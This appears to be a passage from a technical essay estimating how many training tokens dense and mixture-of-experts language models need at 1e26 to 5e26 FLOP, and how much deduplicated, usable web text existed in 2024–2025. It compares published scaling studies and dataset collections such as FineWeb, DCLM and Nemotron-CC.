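This is a very long extrapolation, because a 1e26 FLOP run is more than 300,000 times the size of DeepSeek's largest experiments, compared with 10,000 times for Meta's. Still, DeepSeek's exponent of 0.47 is compatible with the Chinchilla data. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated 0.487 with a standard error of 0.018, which puts DeepSeek's value within one standard error of theirs and Meta's 0.53 more than two standard errors away.

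The steepest rise comes from Imbue, an American AI company. Its *Open-sourcing CARBS* describes more than 400 training runs used to choose settings for a 70-billion-parameter model. The best ratio averaged close to 20 tokens per parameter but increased with compute. Imbue charts this trend but gives no exponent. Nesov reads the chart as a rise from about 12 to 28 tokens per parameter over a hundredfold increase in compute, ending near 3e21 FLOP, which implies that 2b−1 is about 0.18 and b is about 0.59. If the trend continued, the best ratio at 1e26 FLOP would be around 180, which would require 55 trillion tokens. Training at 5e26 FLOP would require about 140 trillion.

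Imbue calls the rise slight and the experiments "a weak signal". The company measured performance after fine-tuning on mostly multiple-choice questions, rather than training loss. It also used more machines for larger models, which changed the batch size (the amount of text processed before each parameter update). The tuning software probably did not cause the rise, since Fetterman (2023) had already used it to reproduce the Chinchilla result.

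Imbue did not follow the trend in its larger runs either. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens and a 70-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion, about 29 tokens per parameter in both cases. It sized the larger run to match Meta's Llama 2 70B, so the result does not test the trend.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Several later studies found ratios near or below 20 tokens per parameter. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports 10 to 12 on two modern collections of web text, with no significant trend as compute increased. If that ratio held at 1e26 FLOP, a developer would need only 13 to 14 trillion tokens.

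Part of the difference from 20 tokens per parameter may come from differences in token length. For *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026), Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues trained about 1,300 models at budgets from 5e18 to 2e21 FLOP while varying the average length of a token. The best number of tokens per parameter changed with token length, but the best number of bytes per parameter stayed close to 60 for English, where a byte stores about one character.

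Two studies can recommend the same amount of text but report different ratios, because their tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, can produce tokens of different lengths. With Llama 3's tokenizer, a token averages 4.57 bytes in the team's English text, so 60 bytes is about 13 tokens. With Llama 2's, a token averaged 3.17 characters in a sample that Meta tested, so 60 bytes is about 19 tokens.

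For ordinary tokenizers, Limisiewicz and colleagues found a data exponent of 0.501, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.471 to 0.532. The interval is wide for an estimate based on 320 training runs. It includes Meta's exponent of 0.53 and just excludes DeepSeek's 0.47. Scaling from 2e21 to 1e26 FLOP with the two ends of the interval gives token counts that differ by a factor of about 1.9.

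Marin, an open research project, ran a larger test with Delphi, a family of models it released in 2026. The largest run used 1e23 FLOP to train a 25-billion-parameter model on about 600 billion tokens, or 24 tokens per parameter. Marin forecast its final loss to within 0.2 percent using 1/300 of the run's compute. This is encouraging evidence that loss can follow a predictable trend well beyond the experiments used to fit it. It is weaker evidence for a ratio of 24, because loss changes little near the best split between parameters and tokens, and 1e23 FLOP is only a thousandth of 1e26.

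### Why the measurements differ

Data quality is one possible cause. Besiroglu and colleagues note that DeepSeek found a lower optimal ratio for higher-quality text. Cleaner text might give a model more to learn per token, so a larger model could make better use of it. If so, a developer who filters text carefully would have less of it but would also need less. However, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* compared several ways of selecting text and found similar ratios for all, so better selection does not always reduce the requirement.

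Researchers also count parameters differently. Some leave out the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The table makes up about half a percent of Llama 3 405B but can account for more than half of a very small model. Leaving it out therefore greatly reduces the parameter count of small models and barely changes that of large ones, so the best model size appears to grow faster with compute, and the best amount of text more slowly. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) cites work that traced part of the disagreement between Kaplan and Chinchilla to this choice. It also cites work that points to how compute was counted for the model's last layer, how the optimiser was tuned, and warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises.

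Training settings differ between studies. Limisiewicz and colleagues used one learning rate and one batch size, while Meta adjusted the learning rate to the model's size and the batch size to the compute budget. If the settings suit some model sizes better than others, those sizes will look better than they should when losses are compared. Videau and colleagues warn that this can shift the apparent best ratio.

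Their main concern, though, is the loss equation. The Chinchilla equation adds a term for limited parameters to a term for limited text, which means that extra text lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the model's size. In two large sets of training runs, Videau and colleagues found that larger models gained more from extra text. They propose raising the sum of the two terms to a power:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

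If k is 1, this is the Chinchilla equation. The team's fits put k between 0.31 and 0.45. The formula for the best split doesn't change, because raising the sum to a positive power doesn't move its lowest point. But fitting the new equation gives different values for the other constants, which changes the split.

The difference was large for Farseer, a public set of about 400 training runs. At 2e25 FLOP, the Chinchilla equation gave about 380 tokens per parameter, or 36 trillion tokens. The new equation and two estimates that assumed no loss equation gave 20 to 40 tokens per parameter, or 8 to 12 trillion tokens. Under the new equation, the ratio fell as compute grew, and extending that trend to 1e26 FLOP gives 17 to 34 tokens per parameter.

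In the team's own training runs, which used 30 percent code and 10 percent mathematics, the ratio rose with compute instead. Videau and colleagues conclude that the direction of the trend depends on the data and the model design. On the original Chinchilla data, the new equation was only about as accurate as the old one, so it gives little reason to revise the Chinchilla figures.

*How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also shows how much the equation matters. It adds batch size to the scaling law and derives the best model size from the result. The derived size agrees with a direct Chinchilla-style fit only within a small range of compute, and the paper cautions against using the new law to divide compute between parameters and text.

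### Dense-model requirements

The Chinchilla rule remains a reasonable central estimate for a dense model. The refit of Meta's runs and the Farseer result are close to it, and most other recent ratios are lower. Meta's published law is a sensible high case, and DeepSeek's exponent is a sensible low one. They give a range of 13 to 28 trillion tokens at 1e26 FLOP, 22 to 49 trillion at 3e26, and 28 to 65 trillion at 5e26. Imbue's trend would require far more, but the evidence for it is too weak to use it as the upper end.

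The table gives training tokens in trillions. The rows for the Chinchilla rule, the 2025 web-text study, Limisiewicz and colleagues, and Marin assume that the ratio stays constant as compute grows.

| Basis | Tokens per parameter at 1e26 FLOP | 1e26 FLOP | 3e26 FLOP | 5e26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla rule | 20 | 18 | 32 | 41 |
| Llama 3, Meta's published law | about 45 | 28 | 49 | 65 |
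| Llama 3 runs, refitted by Czech and colleagues | 17 | 17 | 30 | 38 |
| DeepSeek's exponent, from Nesov | 11 | 13 | 22 | 28 |
| Imbue's chart, as read by Nesov | about 180 | 55 | 105 | 140 |
| *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* | 10–12 | 13–14 | 22–24 | 29–32 |
| Limisiewicz and colleagues, English text | 13 | 15 | 26 | 33 |
| Marin's largest Delphi run | 24 | 20 | 35 | 45 |
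| Farseer runs, fitted by Videau and colleagues | 17–34 | 17–24 | 27–39 | 34–48 |

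## Do mixture-of-experts models need more text?

The token counts so far are for dense models. Many large models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters, the active ones, for each token. Scaling experiments suggest that, for the same compute, such a model should have fewer active parameters than a dense model and train on more text. How much more text it needs at 1e26 FLOP is much less certain.

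### How routing separates size from compute

Each layer of a dense language model has an attention part, which relates tokens to one another, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward block with several, called experts. A small component called the router scores every expert for the current token and sends the token only to the few with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs, weighted by score. Developers also have to keep the load even, for example by raising the scores of underused experts, because otherwise a few experts can end up with most of the tokens.

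*Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025), the main study behind this section's estimates, gives a simple way to count parameters. If the model's internal width is d, the attention part of a layer has 4d² parameters and each full-size expert has 12d². A layer with eight experts therefore has 100d² parameters, but processing a token with one expert uses only 16d². The other seven experts take up memory but do no arithmetic for that token.

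This is why N in the compute formula counts only active parameters. Abnar and colleagues compared the formula's estimates with a detailed count of operations and found that the two were close at every level of sparsity, especially for larger models.

In this example, 12.5 percent of the experts are active but 16 percent of the parameters, because every token uses the attention parameters. Some studies report the active share of experts, and others report the active share of parameters. The estimates below treat the two shares as equal, which slightly overstates how sparse the models are when a study counts experts.

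### Why the best split shifts towards text

Adding experts to a sparse model hardly increases the compute needed per token, unlike adding parameters to a dense model, so a developer can increase the sparse model's capacity without training on less text. Limited capacity then contributes less to the loss, and additional compute lowers the loss more if it is used to train on more text.

The loss equation gives a rough upper limit on this shift. Suppose that idle parameters were just as useful as active ones, and let s be the share that is active. A model with N active parameters then has N/s in total, and the equation becomes:

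L = E + A/(N/s)^α + B/D^β

This is the dense equation with A multiplied by s^α. If α and β are equal, the optimal token count rises by a factor of 1/√s and the optimal active parameter count falls by the same factor. Tokens per active parameter therefore rise by a factor of 1/s, or eightfold when one eighth of the parameters are active. In practice, idle parameters should help less than active ones, so the increase should be smaller.

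### Testing the estimate of three to six times

Abnar and colleagues, at Apple, trained models at five budgets from 3e19 to 1e21 FLOP on parts of RedPajama, an open collection of 1.2 trillion tokens. They tested seven levels of sparsity, with 0, 25, 50, 75, 90, 95 and 98 percent of the experts inactive. Their fitted equation implies that, at 1e21 FLOP, the best dense model has about 2.5 billion parameters, while the best model with one thirty-second of its experts active has about 1.7 billion active parameters and 54 billion in total.

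Sparser models reached a lower loss at every budget when compared at the best size for each level of sparsity. As sparsity increased, the best total size rose and the best number of active parameters fell.

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov estimates from one of the study's charts that a compute-optimal model uses about 3 times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model when one eighth of its parameters are active, and about 6 times as many when one thirty-second are. The chart shows the optimal number of parameters, which the compute formula converts to tokens. With a fixed compute budget C and N active parameters, the ratio of tokens to active parameters is C/(6N²). A threefold increase in this ratio therefore means that the optimal number of active parameters is 58 percent of the dense figure, and a sixfold increase means that it is 41 percent.

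These multipliers are plausible, but the chart gives them only approximately. The study did not train models at either level of sparsity, so both values are interpolated between tested points. The chart also depends on fitting a separate parabola for each budget and level of sparsity, which can misestimate the best model size.

The study's own loss equation gives lower multipliers. At 1e20 FLOP, its constants imply 2.4 times the dense ratio with one eighth active and 3.3 times with one thirty-second. At 1e21 FLOP, these fall to 1.8 and 2.1. But the equation is least reliable for very sparse models. Abnar and colleagues fitted it without the models that had 98 percent of experts inactive, then tested it on them. The equation explained 99 percent of the variation in loss among the models used to fit it, but only 68 percent among the held-out ones.

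The paper's equation also conflicts with its discussion. The equation implies that the multiplier shrinks as compute grows, but according to the discussion, the best number of active parameters falls faster with sparsity at larger budgets, which suggests that the multiplier grows.

### What other experiments found

*Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) reports results from more than 280 models with up to 2.7 billion active parameters and 1 to 32 experts, with each token sent to one expert. It gives the best model size and number of training tokens for three compute budgets. At 1e20 FLOP, the best dense model has 1.7 billion parameters and trains on 9.7 billion tokens, while the best model with 32 experts has 669 million active parameters and trains on 24.9 billion tokens. The paper's figures for 8 and 32 experts imply 3.0 and 6.5 times as many tokens per active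 parameter as for a dense model, almost exactly Nesov's multipliers.

The multipliers fall to 1.7 and 2.4 at 1e22 FLOP. However, the results at 1e20 FLOP deserve more weight, because the models recommended at 1e22 FLOP have 12 to 19 billion active parameters, far more than any the team trained.

Tian, Chen and colleagues at Ant Group (2025) found the opposite trend in *Towards Greater Leverage*. They fitted separate scaling laws to dense models and to models with about one thirteenth of their experts active. The optimal number of tokens grew as compute to the power 0.4905 for the sparse models and 0.4578 for the dense ones. The multiplier therefore rises by about 16 percent for every tenfold increase in compute, from 2.4 at 1e20 FLOP to 5.9 at 1e26. The experiments stopped at 3e20 FLOP, so the 1e26 figure assumes that the small difference between the exponents holds over a further increase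 in compute of more than 300,000 times.

The most recent of these studies, Amazon's *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026), used larger models, with up to 2.7 billion active and 79 billion total parameters. It reports the same general trends as Abnar and colleagues, but its fitted constants give higher multipliers, about 3.6 and 8 at 1e21 FLOP, when each expert is a quarter of the usual width. The dense baseline lies outside the study's data, and many combinations of constants would fit that data about equally well.

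The table compares the multipliers that follow from the four studies. The last column extends each fitted law far beyond its experiments.

| Study | Share active | 1e20 FLOP | 1e21 FLOP | Extended to 1e26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnar and colleagues, loss equation | 1/8 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| | 1/32 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Ludziejewski and colleagues | 1/8 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| | 1/32 | 6.5 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
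| Tian and colleagues | about 1/13 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| Sarkar and colleagues | 1/8 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| | 1/32 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 8.7 |

In all four studies, sparse models should train on more tokens per active parameter than dense ones at 1e20 and 1e21 FLOP, usually two to eight times as many. The studies differ on how this gap changes as compute grows. By 1e26 FLOP, the scaling law from Ludziejewski's team implies that sparse models need less text than dense ones.

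That last result is a poor reason to expect the effect to disappear. The same law gives a best dense ratio of only about 5 tokens per parameter even at 1e22 FLOP, far below most other measurements. The equation from Abnar's team has a similar problem. At 1e26 FLOP it gives a dense model less than one token per parameter, so neither law is usable at that scale.

*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical paper, offers some support for a stable multiplier. It derives an upper bound on a model's error that depends on the number of active parameters, the amount of data and a term for routing, the choice among experts. If the routing term is ignored, the best number of active parameters grows with data at the same rate as in a dense network. However, the bound does not determine how large the multiplier is, and real training may not follow the bound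 closely.

Nesov's multipliers of 3 and 6 are therefore reasonable working values, assuming they stay constant between 1e21 and 1e26 FLOP. They are close to the square roots of 8 and 32, so halving the share of active parameters raises the best ratio by roughly 40 percent.

### Token counts for sparse models

Nesov multiplies a dense-model ratio of 40 tokens per parameter, taken from Meta's Llama 3 report, by 3 and 6 to get 120 and 240 tokens per active parameter. The number of training tokens is √(ratio × C/6), where C is the training compute in FLOP. At 1e26 FLOP, a ratio of 120 gives about 45 trillion tokens for a model with 370 billion active parameters, and a ratio of 240 gives about 63 trillion tokens for one with 260 billion.

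Starting from the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter reduces every token count by 29 percent. At 1e26 FLOP, a model then needs 32 trillion tokens if one eighth of its parameters are active and 45 trillion if one thirty-second are. This lower baseline seems better, since most recent measurements for dense models are near or below 20.

| Basis | Share active | Tokens per active parameter at 1e26 FLOP | 1e26 FLOP | 3e26 FLOP | 5e26 FLOP |
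|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense ratio of 20 | 1/8 | 60 | 32 trillion | 55 trillion | 71 trillion |
| Dense ratio of 20 | 1/32 | 120 | 45 trillion | 77 trillion | 100 trillion |
| Dense ratio of 40 | 1/8 | 120 | 45 trillion | 77 trillion | 100 trillion |
| Dense ratio of 40 | 1/32 | 240 | 63 trillion | 110 trillion | 141 trillion |
| Tian and colleagues, own law | about 1/13 | 52 | 30 trillion | 51 trillion | 65 trillion |

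The dense ratio and the multiplier in the last row come from the same law, so the row is a partial check on the others, which use a dense ratio from another study. Its result is slightly lower than the first row's, even though its models are sparser, because the law's dense ratio falls to about 9 tokens per parameter at 1e26 FLOP, which largely offsets its high multiplier.

### Would GPT-4.5 have been this sparse?

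OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's architecture, so these figures are hypothetical. If the model was dense, the lower requirements from the previous section apply. If it was a mixture-of-experts model, the amount of text required depends on how sparse it was, which is also unknown.

Scaling studies disagree about how sparse mixture-of-experts models should be. Tian and colleagues varied the share of active experts from 100 percent down to 0.8 percent, and the sparsest models had the lowest loss at every budget. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) finds that the best active share is between 20 and 43 percent for models with 20 billion to 1 trillion total parameters. At 20 percent, the square-root pattern multiplies the dense ratio by about 2.2. If the dense ratio is 20 tokens per parameter, training at 1e26 FLOP would need 27 trillion tokens.

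Hardware is a more practical limit. A model that uses 260 billion parameters at a time, one thirty-second of its total, would have about 8.4 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, they would take up 17 terabytes. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of the model would need 27 such servers. Ludziejewski and colleagues found that, with memory held fixed, the best number of experts falls as the training budget grows.

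Very sparse models can also use chips less efficiently, because training them requires more communication between chips. Sarkar and colleagues considered an example with four servers running for five days. Based on FLOP alone, the best model in their range had 98.5 percent of its parameters inactive, but the servers could not finish training it in that time. A less sparse model that used the chips better had a lower predicted loss. Lower utilisation also reduces the FLOP budget a given cluster can deliver, and therefore the amount of text needed. If a sparse design cut utilisation by a quarter, the token count would fall by 13 percent.

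Reading comprehension is another reason to want more active parameters than the scaling laws recommend. Abnar and colleagues found that sparse models did worse on it than dense models with the same loss, so a developer who cared about such tasks might choose a less sparse model and use less text.

These limits make it more plausible that GPT-4.5 activates one eighth of its parameters per token than one thirty-second, although Nesov cites DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, as a model with the smaller fraction. If the optimal ratio for a dense model is 20 tokens per parameter, a model with one eighth of its parameters active needs about 55 trillion tokens at 3e26 FLOP, compared with 32 trillion for a dense model.

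A developer with less text than this could still benefit from a sparse model. Tian and colleagues trained a sparse model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense one with 6.1 billion on the same 1 trillion tokens. The sparse model matched the dense one with less than a seventh of the compute. A developer would need the larger token counts to get the most out of a fixed compute budget. With fewer tokens, a sparse model would lose some of its advantage, but it would not necessarily be worse than a dense model trained on the same text.

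## How much usable web text was there in 2024–2025?

Only the web is large enough to supply the tens of trillions of tokens that compute-optimal training needs near 10^26 FLOP. A developer with its own crawler, a program that downloads web pages in bulk, could probably have gathered about 30 trillion unique, usable tokens in 2024–2025. The plausible range is wide, from 10 trillion to 100 trillion, because estimates for the whole web are far larger than the collections researchers have built, and most of those collections contain many copies of the same text.

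### Epoch AI's estimate of the indexed web

The best-known estimate of how much text exists online comes from Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024). The researchers began with the indexed web, the pages that search engines list, and used the size of Google's index as a stand-in. To estimate that size, they measured how common each of 100 words was in a large sample of clean web pages and looked up how many results Google reports for it. If a word appears on 1 percent of the sampled pages and Google reports 2 billion results, the index should hold about 200 billion pages. The median estimate was 250 billion pages, with a 95 percent interval of 100 billion to 1,200 billion.

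To convert pages into tokens, the team used statistics from Common Crawl, a public archive that has published snapshots of the web since 2007. The average page had about 7,000 bytes of plain text, not counting the code that controls its layout, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. This gives:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 438 trillion tokens

The published median is somewhat higher, at 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 percent interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. It is probably higher because Villalobos and colleagues combined ranges instead of single values, and the ranges extend further above their medians than below them. For example, the top of the range for pages is almost five times the median, and the bottom is two fifths of it.

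Common Crawl has about 75 billion unique web addresses, so the same calculation gives about 130 trillion tokens. Its snapshots contain many more pages in total because the crawler revisits the same addresses.

The number of pages is the weakest part of the estimate. The team took its result counts from Google's search API, which reports about twice as many results as the ordinary search page. Using the lower counts would halve the total. The estimate could also be too low, because Common Crawl may underrepresent languages other than English. About 45 percent of its pages are in English, but one survey puts the English share of the whole web at only 20 percent. If the survey is right, the true stock could be up to 2.25 times as large.

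Villalobos and colleagues assume that the indexed web grows by 0 to 10 percent a year, and Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, put the figure at about 7 percent in *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* (Quach, 2024). Growth at these rates matters little over a year or two, so one estimate can serve for both 2024 and 2025.

### Applying the 10 to 40 percent judgement

Much of this text is of little use for training. Villalobos and colleagues estimate, with 95 percent confidence, that developers can use 10 to 40 percent of deduplicated web text without a significant loss of performance. They cite a study in which the best results came from discarding half of an already filtered and deduplicated collection, which left about 10 percent of the original text.

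The table applies both ends of that range to the raw totals, in trillions of tokens. It leaves out any benefit from repeated training.

| Stock | Raw tokens | 10 percent usable | 40 percent usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 13 | 52 |
| Indexed web, median | 510 | 51 | 204 |
| Indexed web, top of the interval | 2,100 | 210 | 840 |

Epoch AI's summary of the work gives a headline "effective" stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. That figure already accounts for training on the same text several times, which increased the estimate by a factor of 2 to 5. Dividing 300 trillion by those factors gives 60 trillion to 150 trillion unique tokens, consistent with the table's middle row. Multiplying 300 trillion by a number of epochs would therefore count the repetition twice.

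Opinions about what is usable have also changed quickly. In 2022, Epoch AI estimated that about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text existed, split roughly evenly between the web and curated sources such as books and papers. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text could outperform curated text, and Epoch AI raised its estimate fivefold before accounting for repetition. Sevilla told Quach that his team had become less sure how important it was to train only on high-quality text.

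The table also calls for caution because multiplying the raw totals by the 10 to 40 percent range overstates the supply. The range applies to deduplicated text, but the raw totals count unique pages, and thousands of pages can carry the same article or product description. The collections that researchers have built give a better idea of how large the overstatement is.

### What filtering removes

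Builders of a web collection first have to separate each page's main text from its menus, advertisements and code. Common Crawl's own plain-text version of each page still contains much of the menu text. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared this version with the output of two more careful extraction programs. Models trained on either program's output scored at least 2.5 points higher on a group of 22 tests than models trained on Common Crawl's version.

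The choice of extraction program also affects how much text is left. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024), an Nvidia study, compared two programs on 13 Common Crawl snapshots. After the same filtering and deduplication, one left 994 billion English tokens and the other 1,380 billion. Without the filters, the second program's total rose to 1,804 billion.

The next step is to filter the text with simple rules. To build FineWeb, an English collection from the company Hugging Face, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024, *The FineWeb Datasets*) blocked addresses known for adult content, kept pages that a language detector classified as English, and removed pages with signs of poor quality or heavy repetition. They also tested rules from an older collection, C4. Dropping every line without closing punctuation improved results more than any other single rule, but it removed about 30 percent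 of the tokens. The other C4 rules combined improved results even more and removed only about 7 percent.

Rules like these also discard good text. Su and colleagues found that the usual filters removed 18 percent of the tokens that a separate quality classifier rated highly, so they applied the filters only to lower-rated pages.

Many teams then use a classifier, a small model that scores each page, to select the best ones. Li and colleagues trained theirs to recognise pages resembling answers to questions and instructions, and found that keeping the top 10 percent worked better than keeping 15 or 20 percent. However, the models in that test had 7 billion parameters and trained on 138 billion tokens selected from a pool of 7.85 trillion, or 57 tokens of raw text for every training token. A run on 30 trillion tokens would have only eight, even with the team's full pool of 240 trillion, so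 its developer could not be nearly as selective.

Su and colleagues tested a less selective approach over a longer run, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. Of these, 7.2 trillion came from their own collection, which includes some lower-quality pages and 1.9 trillion tokens of text written by a language model. The model scored 70.3 on MMLU's exam questions, compared with 65.3 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which also trained on 15 trillion tokens. This is good evidence that usable text can extend well beyond the top tenth of pages, although the synthetic text may account for part of the gain.

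### What deduplication removes

*CCNet* (2019) found that duplicated paragraphs made up 70 percent of the text in a single Common Crawl snapshot. Some were copies of whole articles, but many were navigation menus, cookie warnings and contact details. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes templated pages, such as licences that differ only in the names, or filler text that many sites use to attract search engines. Snapshots also duplicate one another because the crawler keeps downloading pages that have not changed.

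Exact copies are easy to find, but near copies require a method such as MinHash. Penedo and colleagues broke each page into overlapping five-word sequences and reduced these to 112 numbers, each from a different function. They divided the numbers into 14 groups of eight. Two pages counted as duplicates if all eight numbers matched in at least one group.

The chance that any one number matches equals the overlap between the pages, s, which is the number of sequences they share divided by the number found in either. The chance of identifying the pages as duplicates is therefore:

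P = 1 − (1 − s^8)^14

The method detects about 77 percent of pairs that overlap by 75 percent, almost all pairs that overlap by 90 percent, and only 5 percent of pairs that overlap by 50 percent. The number of "unique" tokens in a collection therefore depends partly on where its builders set this threshold.

How much text remains after deduplication depends even more on which pages teams compare. Comparing every page with every other takes a lot of memory and computing time, so many teams deduplicate only within each snapshot or within separate parts of the archive. This leaves copies that appear in different snapshots or parts.

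*FLUX* (2026) shows how large the overlap can be even over a short period. Its two snapshots from late 2025 had 602 billion tokens after filtering, and deduplicating them together left 398 billion, about a third less. Multiplying this result by 58 to cover the archive's 116 snapshots would greatly overstate the total, because each further snapshot has more earlier text to overlap with. When Penedo and colleagues deduplicated FineWeb's oldest snapshots against all the newer ones, they removed up to 90 percent of the text in the oldest snapshots.

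### The collections that researchers have built

The largest public pool of web text is DCLM, from Li and colleagues. It holds 240 trillion tokens from every Common Crawl snapshot before 2023, without filtering or deduplication. This exceeds Epoch AI's estimate of 130 trillion for Common Crawl because the pool includes repeat crawls of the same pages. It has 200 billion documents, compared with 75 billion unique addresses in Common Crawl. At the pool's average of 1,200 tokens per document, 75 billion pages would hold about 90 trillion tokens, a little below Epoch AI's range for Common Crawl.

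Filtering and deduplication greatly reduce the amount of usable web text. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) reports that more than 20 trillion tokens remain after simple filtering rules and a first round of deduplication. Li and colleagues' classifier reduces this to 3.8 trillion. Most of those tokens are in near copies, and Su and colleagues estimate that full deduplication would leave about 1 trillion.

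FineWeb also shrinks with filtering and deduplication. Penedo and colleagues got 36 trillion English tokens from 96 snapshots after basic filtering. Deduplicating each snapshot separately left 20 trillion, and further filtering left the 15 trillion they released. The blog Educating Silicon estimates that full deduplication would leave 3 trillion to 4 trillion. FineWeb has since grown to more than 18.5 trillion tokens, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026). However, the newer snapshots also add more copies of old pages.

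*Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) is a larger collection with the same problem. It has 24 trillion tokens from 101 snapshots, deduplicated only within each snapshot.

Su and colleagues did deduplicate across snapshots, and found 4.4 trillion tokens of original English text in 99 snapshots up to mid-2024, counting pages of every quality level. When Nvidia later trained the model described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it used only the pages of medium quality or better, which held about 3.1 trillion tokens in the original collection. The newer version of the collection gained more than 2.5 trillion tokens, but a language model produced 2.1 trillion of them by rewriting existing pages.

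*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, gives a larger count than 4.4 trillion tokens. Its web pool has 8.1 trillion, of which 4.5 trillion went into the training mix. Even careful teams' counts can differ by a factor of two, depending on what text they extract and what they count as a copy.

| Collection | Deduplication | Tokens | Estimate after full deduplication |
|---|---|---|---|
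| DCLM pool | None | 240 trillion | – |
| DCLM, best 10 percent of pages | In separate parts | 3.8 trillion | 1 trillion |
| FineWeb (2024) | Within each snapshot | 15 trillion | 3–4 trillion |
| Essential-Web | Within each snapshot | 24 trillion | – |
| Nemotron-CC, original text | Across snapshots | 4.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion |

Other recent collections add languages and file types. Hugging Face's FineWeb2 has about 20 terabytes of text in more than 1,000 languages other than English, or roughly 5 trillion tokens at 4 bytes per token. HPLT 3.0 combines crawls from the Internet Archive and Common Crawl, and has about 30 trillion tokens in nearly 200 languages. FinePDFs has about 3 trillion tokens from PDF files, which ordinary web collections mostly leave out. Some of those files are papers and books, so a total that also counts papers and books separately would count them twice.

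### Why FineWeb kept some duplicates

Hugging Face first made a fully deduplicated version of FineWeb, with 4 trillion tokens, but did not release it. Models trained on a sample of it did hardly better than models trained on text with all the duplicates left in.

To find out why, Penedo and colleagues looked at a snapshot from 2013. Full deduplication had kept 31 billion of its tokens and removed about 460 billion. The team deduplicated the removed text separately, which left 171 billion tokens. They then trained one model on this text and another on the 31 billion tokens that had been kept. The model trained on the removed text did better. The kept text contained more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages.

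This happened because the team had worked backwards from the newest snapshot, removing from each older one any text that also appeared in a later one. Good pages tend to stay online for years, so the crawler finds them again and the older copies are removed. Old snapshots are left mostly with text that nobody kept online, and random sampling from the result gives this text too much weight.

When Penedo and colleagues deduplicated each snapshot separately, the results improved to match those of RefinedWeb, one of the best public collections at the time. They suspect that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing groups of hundreds of thousands of copies. Removing a few dozen copies of a page may do harm, because the number of copies is a rough sign of the page's quality.

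The experiment supports training on popular pages more often, but doing so does not increase the amount of unique text. FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens already contain several copies of many pages, so four epochs of training on it may repeat some pages dozens of times. Instead of keeping duplicates, Su and colleagues deduplicated fully, sorted the remaining pages by quality, and matched the DCLM collection's results on MMLU with about four times as much unique text.

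### From text that exists to text a developer could collect

Common Crawl covers only part of the web. It misses PDF files, pages behind a login and pages that load their content by running code in the browser. It also misses many ordinary pages, since Google's index seems to be more than three times as large. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers, so they could have collected much of this text, but neither has published how much it collected.

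Educating Silicon guesses, by reasoning it calls "extremely crude", that there are 60 trillion to 160 trillion tokens of high-quality web text in all languages. The guess builds on all 15 trillion tokens in FineWeb, though only 3 trillion to 4 trillion of them are unique, so it supports Epoch AI's median less than it seems to. If three quarters of the text beyond FineWeb were also copies, the unique total would be 15 trillion to 40 trillion tokens.

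Much more text exists behind logins. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the whole web, including pages that search engines cannot reach, holds about 3,100 trillion tokens, and that Facebook alone has about 100 trillion. Educating Silicon suggests 140 trillion for Facebook. Very little of this text was available for a GPT-4.5-class run. Several competing companies control it, using it would violate users' privacy, and short posts and comments are probably worth less for training than ordinary web pages. OpenAI did tell Nature in 2024 that it used "partnerships for non-public data".

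Website owners were also closing off text that had been open. A Nature feature on the data shortage reports an audit of the best and most widely used sources in three web collections, which found that the share of tokens off limits to crawlers rose from less than 3 percent in 2023 to between 20 and 33 percent in 2024. The share for the web as a whole may be lower, since the audit covered the most valuable sites. The restrictions affect new crawls more than old ones. A developer preparing a run for mid-2024 could still have had copies from earlier years, and Common Crawl's archive goes back much further.

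Developers who used only web text with a clear open licence would have had very little of it. The web portion of *Common Corpus* (2025), a collection of openly licensed and public-domain text, has only 73 billion tokens. The estimates here assume that developers also used web text without such a licence, as they generally did.

Educating Silicon estimates that Common Crawl has 18 trillion tokens of non-English text comparable to FineWeb, before full deduplication. Restricting a collection to English would cut the supply by more than half. A developer can include all languages, but 1 trillion tokens of Polish or Japanese may improve a model's English less than 1 trillion tokens of English would.

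By 2025, developers could assemble tens of trillions of training tokens. Alibaba reported 36 trillion for Qwen3, and Meta reported about 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. Neither figure is a count of unique web text, because Alibaba's includes text generated by its earlier models, Meta's includes images and video, and both companies also used sources other than the web.

### Low, middle and high estimates

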